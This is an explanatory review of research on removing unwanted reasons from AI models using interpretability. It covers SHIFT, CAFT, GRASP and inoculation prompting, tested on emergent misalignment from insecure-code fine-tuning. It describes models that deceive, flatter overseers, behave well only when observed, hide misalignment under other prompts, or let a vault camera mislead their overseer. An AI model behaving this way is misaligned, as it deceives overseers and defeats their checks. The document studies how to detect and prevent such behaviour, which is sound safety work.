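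The vault system is already doing something wrong that the overseer can't see. The coding model may have behaved perfectly every time someone checked, but it might misbehave elsewhere. Marks was mainly concerned with the first kind of failure.

He simplified both to a problem about classifiers, which he called discriminating behaviourally identical classifiers. Two classifiers C₁ and C₂ are behaviourally identical on a set of inputs if

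C₁(x) = C₂(x) for every x in the set

One of the two classifiers does the intended task. The other does a related task and is less accurate on the full range of inputs, but the two agree on an ambiguous set. Someone has to work out which classifier does the intended task from a description of that task, the ambiguous set and the classifiers' activations, without any labelled example on which they disagree. In the hard version of the problem, the person sees no task inputs from outside the ambiguous set. In the relaxed version, the person may see inputs on which the classifiers disagree, but not the correct labels.

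| | Professions | Truth | Vault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended question | Is this person a nurse or a professor? | Is this statement true? | Is the diamond in the vault? |
| Unintended question | Is this person a woman or a man? | Would a smart person think it true? | Does the diamond appear on the camera? |
| Ambiguous set | Male professors and female nurses | Statements that smart people judge reliably | Cases in which the camera is accurate |

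The profession experiment had only one classifier, so Marks described how to extend SHIFT to a pair. A person would inspect the features behind each classifier's accuracy on the ambiguous set, flag the suspicious ones and prefer the classifier with fewer flags. But the count doesn't reflect how much a classifier depends on each feature. If one classifier depended heavily on a single general feature for gender and another depended slightly on ten narrow ones, the rule would choose the first, even though it is worse. Adding up the flagged features' indirect effects would avoid this.

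Marks counted SHIFT as a solution to the hard version. One objection is that the inspector's excerpts come from general text, where a gender classifier and a profession classifier would often disagree. Marks replied that the ambiguous biographies alone would probably have been enough to interpret the features. An inspector who saw only those biographies couldn't rule out that a feature tracks feminine pronouns only when they refer to nurses, but Marks considered that hypothesis far-fetched. He granted that larger models and subtler behaviour could make such hypotheses harder to rule out.

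### From professions to oversight

The argument from the profession experiment to the oversight of AI systems has five premises:

1. Labels cannot separate the wanted reason from the unwanted one.
2. The model represents both reasons internally.
3. The sparse autoencoder's dictionary has features for them.
4. A person who reads the unwanted features recognises them as unwanted.
5. Ablating those features leaves the wanted behaviour in place.

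All five conditions held well enough for nurses and professors. The method requires all of them, and any could fail in other cases. If each had an independent 80% chance of holding, all five would hold only about a third of the time.

#### Labels and staged examples

Real oversight rarely starts from data as ambiguous as the male professors and female nurses. Marks called the premise that two models behave identically a pessimistic assumption, and accepted that this would hardly ever be true of real models. He meant the assumption to describe the limits of people's ability to judge outputs.

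People can often get around those limits by staging examples. The vault's owner could remove the diamond, tamper with the camera and record the right answer. A few hundred staged cases would provide disambiguating labels, and simply retraining the last layer on them might then be enough. Staging works less well if the model can detect differences between staged and real thefts, and it fails when nobody knows the right answer, as with a scientific claim beyond human understanding. The premise is therefore stronger for truth than for the vault, even though the vault is easier to inspect.

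#### Reasons inside the model

Some evidence suggests that language models represent information they don't state in their answers. When models were trained to give untrue answers in certain contexts, linear probes on their middle layers could still recover the truth in those contexts, and probes trained on easy questions worked well on hard ones.

A more direct example is emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, also behaves badly on unrelated subjects. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier work reporting that a single direction in the activations controls this behaviour, and that ablating the direction neutralises it across quite different fine-tuned models.

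Gender is a property of the text that any model of English has to track. A reason such as "this answer will please the overseer" is a property of the model's own processing, and it may not have a direction of its own. Even a concept with a clear direction may have several. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) compared two ways of making an image classifier ignore a spurious concept, projecting out the concept's dictionary direction and training the classifier on altered images. Projection had an improvement score of 53.4 on one dataset and 22.6 on photographs sorted by hair colour, while training on altered images scored 84.7 and 70.6. The study attributes the difference to large vision models spreading a concept over redundant directions, so that removing one leaves the others.

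#### Features for reasons

Marks accepted that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) may miss some of a model's processing. He set this problem aside by assuming that they capture everything important, which he called unrealistic. The SAE error term mattered little for professions because the features captured enough of the gender signal that ablating them made it weaker than the profession signal. For a rarer and more abstract concept, the dictionary may have no feature.

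*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) trained probes to detect deception in Gemma-2-27B, using either the model's ordinary activations about two thirds of the way through the network or the SAE features of those activations. The features did about as well or slightly worse on most datasets and with most types of probe. At this one layer of one model, the dictionary therefore preserved the information about deception but didn't make it easier to separate from everything else, which is what SHIFT needs a dictionary to do. The main exception was a setting involving pressure and harm, where the features improved some scores and seemed to help separate deception from other safety-related signals. SHIFT would be most useful in settings like this, where another signal overlaps with the target.

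*Cyclic Ablation* (2025) used autoencoders to look for deception features in DistilGPT-2, a model about the size of Pythia-70M. Autoencoders trained on the whole residual stream caused a catastrophic rise in perplexity, so the experiment used only the MLP blocks of two layers. The paper defined deception as giving a false answer to a prompt that requires one. A model that does this is following instructions, which is quite different from misleading an overseer.

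#### Recognising a bad reason

Marks expected his method to fail completely at this step when applied to truth. The bad classifier might use a feature for "true according to smart humans" and the good one a feature for "true", and he saw no way for an inspector to tell the two features apart. The method would then replace a hard question about behaviour with an equally hard question about features.

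The excerpts would help little. Suppose the two concepts differ on 1% of the statements in general text and the inspector reads 20 random excerpts for a feature. The chance that at least one excerpt distinguishes the concepts is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. But that excerpt would be something like a false statement that smart people believe. The inspector probably believes it too, and so would take the feature's activity there as a sign that it tracks the truth. By contrast, any sentence about a female lawyer is enough to distinguish gender from profession.

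The evidence may also support several explanations. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) searched for explanations of a trained MLP's behaviour that met fixed standards of validity, and found many circuits that reproduced the behaviour perfectly, with several valid interpretations of each. This is a problem for SHIFT only when the explanations lead to different decisions about whether to ablate a feature. For professions, it made no difference whether a feature tracked women or only married women, but a feature that might track "correct" or "convincing" is relevant if it tracks "correct" and harmful if it tracks "convincing".

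Marks suggested two ways forward. The first is to interpret a feature by its role in the model's circuits, as well as by the text that activates it and the words it promotes. For example, a feature for how smart the questioner is would be a warning sign if the classifier used it to choose its answer, but not if it used the feature only to phrase the answer. The second is to choose problems where bad reasons are easy to recognise, and he considered the vault the best candidate. The bad classifier's answer always depends on what the camera shows, so features for cameras should be prominent in its circuit.

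Camera features may be a less clear sign, however. Camera footage is good evidence about a diamond unless someone has tampered with the camera, so the good classifier is likely to use it too. The inspector would have to decide how much dependence on the camera is too much, because ablating every camera feature could remove legitimate evidence. The feature that mixes care work with women poses the same problem, and moderately reliable judges would find camera features harder to judge than pronoun features.

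#### Keeping the wanted behaviour

Unlike the profession classifier, a general model needs many of the concepts that could also serve as bad reasons. Without a concept of what people approve of, it would be worse at predicting how a letter will be received or noticing that a remark is rude. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues argue for removing the new link between the concept and the task while leaving the concept in place.

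Training the whole model instead of only a probe adds the risk that the model will strengthen a faint remaining signal or store the concept along a new direction.

### Concept ablation fine-tuning

The profession case leaves out an abstract concept, a model that itself trains under the ablation and a cue that isn't tied to single words. Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt and co-authors, including Marks and Karvonen, introduced in 2025, covers all three to some degree. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, re-implemented it and described its steps:

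1. Fine-tune the model on the task and record how its residual-stream activations change.
2. Look for directions that account for the change, either with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variation, or among the features of a sparse autoencoder.
3. Have a person or a language model read the texts on which each direction is most active, and choose the directions that represent the unwanted concept.
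4. Fine-tune the model with those directions ablated at several layers.
5. Remove the ablation before using the model.

The ablation is a projection. If the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span the chosen directions, each activation h becomes

h′ = h − QQᵀh

The projection also affects the gradients that train the model. For a training loss L, the chain rule gives

∇ₕL = (I − QQᵀ) ∇ₕ′L

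so the layers above the ablation can't read the concept along these directions, and the layers below get no training signal to write it there.

SHIFT keeps its ablation in the finished classifier and CAFT doesn't, which can matter when the ablation is incomplete. In a toy case, profession (P) has strength 2 and gender (G) has strength 5, but the classifier reads gender from a later layer, where an earlier ablation has cut its strength to 1. Training gives the two signals weights in the proportion 2 to 1, so the score is 4P + G and the classifier follows profession. Removing the ablation returns gender to strength 5 but leaves its weight at 1, so the score becomes 4P + 5G and the classifier follows gender. A complete ablation avoids this because gender gets no weight in training.

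#### Insecure code

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues explain emergent misalignment as a spurious correlation. The researchers who discovered it had a language model write the insecure code and told it to hide the vulnerabilities, as a malicious programmer would. Every example therefore fits both "write insecure code" and "act like a malicious person", much as every biography in the ambiguous set can be sorted by either gender or profession. When the original researchers presented the same code as teaching material, the broad misalignment did not appear.

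The test uses a coding model with 32 billion parameters. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues asked each fine-tuned version eight general questions 100 times and counted the misaligned answers, both among all answers and after removing the incoherent ones, as Casademunt and co-authors did. The task score is the share of vulnerable code on 1,000 held-out coding prompts. Higher is better because the score measures whether the model learned its narrow task. The model scored 39.9% before fine-tuning.

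| Method | Misaligned, coherent answers only | Misaligned, all answers | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0% | 59.1% | 93.9% |
| CAFT with PCA directions | 0.5% | – | 84.8% |
| CAFT with SAE features | 2.4% | – | 87.3% |
| Gradient projection, labelled direction, 1 epoch | 0.6% | 1.0% | 78.8% |
| Gradient projection, labelled direction, 2 epochs | 3.3% | 9.8% | 93.6% |
| GRASP, 2 epochs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.2% |
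| GRASP, 3 epochs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 92.3% |

CAFT with PCA removed about seven eighths of the misaligned answers and kept 83% of the task-score gain from fine-tuning. With SAE features, CAFT removed only two fifths of the misaligned answers and kept 88% of the gain. If the SAE figure also came from 800 answers, that would be about 19 misaligned answers, against 32 without intervention, a difference that chance could nearly explain. So on the test closest to Marks's original motivation, the sparse autoencoder was worse at removing the unwanted behaviour than a standard statistical method that needs no dictionary. Its slightly better task score did not make up for this.

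The figures also depend heavily on the scoring rule. Ordinary fine-tuning gives 59.1% misaligned answers by one rule and 4.0% by the other. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues report no score on all answers for CAFT and seem to have copied its two rows from the published work, so its performance on that measure is unknown.

The labelled-direction rows show the risk of training for longer. That method estimated a direction from answers labelled as aligned or misaligned and removed it from the gradients. Misalignment rose from 0.6% after one epoch to 3.3% after two, probably because the model had begun to represent the malicious persona along other directions.

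#### Blocking the correlation and keeping the concept

GRASP, the method that Gilligan-Lee and colleagues propose, needs neither labels nor an inspector. It relies on LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that keeps the original weights and adds a small trained matrix ΔW to many of them. GRASP fine-tunes the model once and takes the strongest component of each ΔW, which has an input direction v and an output direction u, both of length one. It discards this first version and fine-tunes again, removing the part of every gradient g that lies along that component:

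g′ = g − ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩ uvᵀ

The model keeps whatever it already represented there, but training can hardly add to it.

This assumes that the strongest component is the unwanted one. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues justify the assumption by arguing that an unexpected correlation produces larger gradients than a task the model can already partly do. Let a be the average size of the unwanted part of the gradient, and m the size of the task's average part, spread evenly over r components. With enough data, they show that the match between the component that GRASP finds and the unwanted one is at least

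1 − 2m / (a√r)

where 1 is a perfect match. If m is half of a and the task spreads over 16 components, the match is at least 0.75. If m equals a and r is 4, the bound is zero and guarantees nothing. A mild spurious cue could therefore lead GRASP to block part of the task instead, and an inspector would still be useful for checking what the component represents.

They also tested a smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, on two other datasets. One contains subtly wrong medical advice, which again causes misalignment on other subjects. The other contains financial posts from Reddit, 70% of them right-leaning, which shift the model's answers on unrelated political topics further right. Here they applied every intervention to the directions that GRASP finds, so the rows differ mainly in where the intervention happens.

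| Intervention | Medical: misaligned answers | Medical: adherence to the training style (0–5) | Politics: right-leaning answers | Politics: quality of financial content (0–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | – | – | 33.6% | 1.69 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 2.7% | 2.28 | 47.3% | 0.77 |
| Activations ablated during training, as in CAFT | 1.3% | 2.85 | 45.9% | 0.87 |
| Activations ablated after training | 0.3% | 1.18 | 41.6% | 0.82 |
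| Gradients blocked during training (GRASP) | 0.5% | 2.28 | 39.7% | 0.99 |

Of these methods, ablating activations after training is the closest to SHIFT without retraining. It almost eliminated the misalignment caused by the medical data, but the model refused 65 of the 800 general questions and properly engaged with only 33% of the medical ones. This is direct evidence that ablation can damage wanted behaviour in a model that writes text. CAFT's version did less damage but was also less effective, halving misalignment and removing only a tenth of the political drift. None of these experiments uses a dictionary or a judge, so they test the kind of intervention, not the choice of features.

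#### Nine pairs of traits

Insecure code is an awkward test because the wanted task is harmful. Riché and colleagues built nine training sets that each combine a wanted trait with a separate unwanted one. For example, they translated reckless advice about extreme sports into French and fine-tuned a model on it. The model should learn to answer in French without becoming broadly misaligned. Every training example shows both traits, as in the ambiguous set.

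Their version of CAFT took its candidate directions from a model that had learned only the unwanted trait. For each of three layers, it kept the five largest principal components. For each component, a language model read the 20 passages that activated it most strongly in each direction and scored the component's relevance to the unwanted trait from 0 to 100. During training, CAFT ablated the components that scored 70 or more.

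This search had more information than SHIFT's inspector gets, because it used separate examples of the unwanted trait and the passages included examples of the wanted trait alone. CAFT still did worse on average than the best alternatives. One of those was inoculation prompting, which tells the model to show the unwanted trait during training and drops the instruction afterwards. Another, preventative steering, adds the trait's direction to the activations during training instead of removing it. Riché and colleagues' own method uses a removable set of weights to produce the trait during training. All three supply the trait from outside, which reduces the training pressure on the model to learn it.

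The confidence intervals are wide and the results differ a good deal between the nine sets. Riché and colleagues also chose the best of three variants of inoculation prompting and preventative steering on four of the sets, while CAFT had a single configuration and did not use SAE features. But CAFT failed to suppress sycophancy, the closest trait in these tests to "do what looks good to the overseer", when the model had no prior training as an assistant. Only Riché and colleagues' own methods suppressed it even partly in that case.

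#### Simpler methods and hidden failures

Inoculation prompting, like word deletion for the biographies, is a baseline that needs no access to the model's internals. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that adding one sentence to the training data's system prompt, calling the model a malicious, evil assistant, greatly reduced emergent misalignment in several settings and preserved the narrow behaviour. CAFT has to outperform inoculation prompting to justify the extra work.

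A low rate of misaligned answers can also hide misalignment that appears under other prompts. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the same instruction and then tried other system prompts. Harmless ones, such as a prompt calling the model "a maximally truth-seeking AI", brought back substantial misalignment. The original GPT-4.1 and a version fine-tuned on secure code did not show it under those prompts. The eight standard questions might miss misalignment after CAFT in the same way, so a good score on them is weaker evidence of removal than it seems. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) concludes that no method yet robustly prevents emergent misalignment without considerable downsides.

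### Safety-relevant tests since the profession experiment

Hua ended his criticism of the biographies by proposing better tests. He wanted researchers to use SHIFT to build a better deception probe, to make reward models less sycophantic, and to tell ordinary models from deliberately misaligned ones that cheat for reward or behave well only when observed. In each case he asked them to compare SHIFT with simpler tools, such as linear probes.

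**Deception probes.** *Beyond Liars' Bench* compared dictionary features with ordinary activations as inputs for a probe, but it didn't ablate any features that a judge had found irrelevant. To test SHIFT, one could train a probe on data in which every lie is about a harmful subject and every honest answer is about a harmless one. An inspector would reject the features for harmful subjects, and the retrained probe would be tested on lies about harmless subjects. The result in the pressure-and-harm setting suggests this is worth trying, but a word list for harmful subjects might work just as well.

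Researchers have done the most work on reward models. Sun and colleagues reduced a preference for formatting, and Liu and colleagues reduced the influence of length, confidence and sycophancy. Both teams knew which attributes they wanted to remove and generated examples of them. Neither tried what Marks claimed as SHIFT's advantage, which is that a person can read through a model's most influential features and find an unwanted reason that nobody had named.

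**Misaligned test models.** Deliberately misaligned models may be too easy to inspect. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models fine-tuned for narrow purposes, including false beliefs, secret words and emergent misalignment. The difference between a model's activations before and after fine-tuning revealed the subject of the training data, even on the first few words of unrelated text. A language model given these differences identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning more than twice as well as one that could only chat with the models, and specific details over 30 times as well. The suspected cause of these traces is overfitting, because mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data removed most of them, though this sometimes also made the models learn their intended purpose less well.

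A bad reason that a model learns gradually from many kinds of data would probably leave a fainter trace than the malicious persona does in a model trained only on insecure code. Finding that persona is therefore an easier test than finding a gradually learned reason, which matters more. The same caution applies to CAFT's results, because its search for directions also starts from the changes that fine-tuning causes.

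As of October 2026, no published work seems to have run SHIFT on the vault problem, although Marks recommended it and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has published a benchmark for the problem. No one seems to have used feature ablation to choose between two models that behave identically in training, either. The first experiment would need a classifier that relies on the camera and a held-out set of cases with tampered cameras for scoring. It should also include two simple baselines, one that deletes the camera readings from the input and one that retrains on a few staged thefts.

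In real use there would be no second set to score against. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that evidence about a model's internals is unlikely to convince people unless behaviour supports it, for example when suspicious internal reasoning also predicts what the model does. If so, a list of suspicious features would persuade the fewest people when behaviour reveals nothing. Marks described a more modest use that avoids this difficulty. If a model's features suggest that it is paying unusual attention to one camera, an overseer can inspect that camera for tampering.
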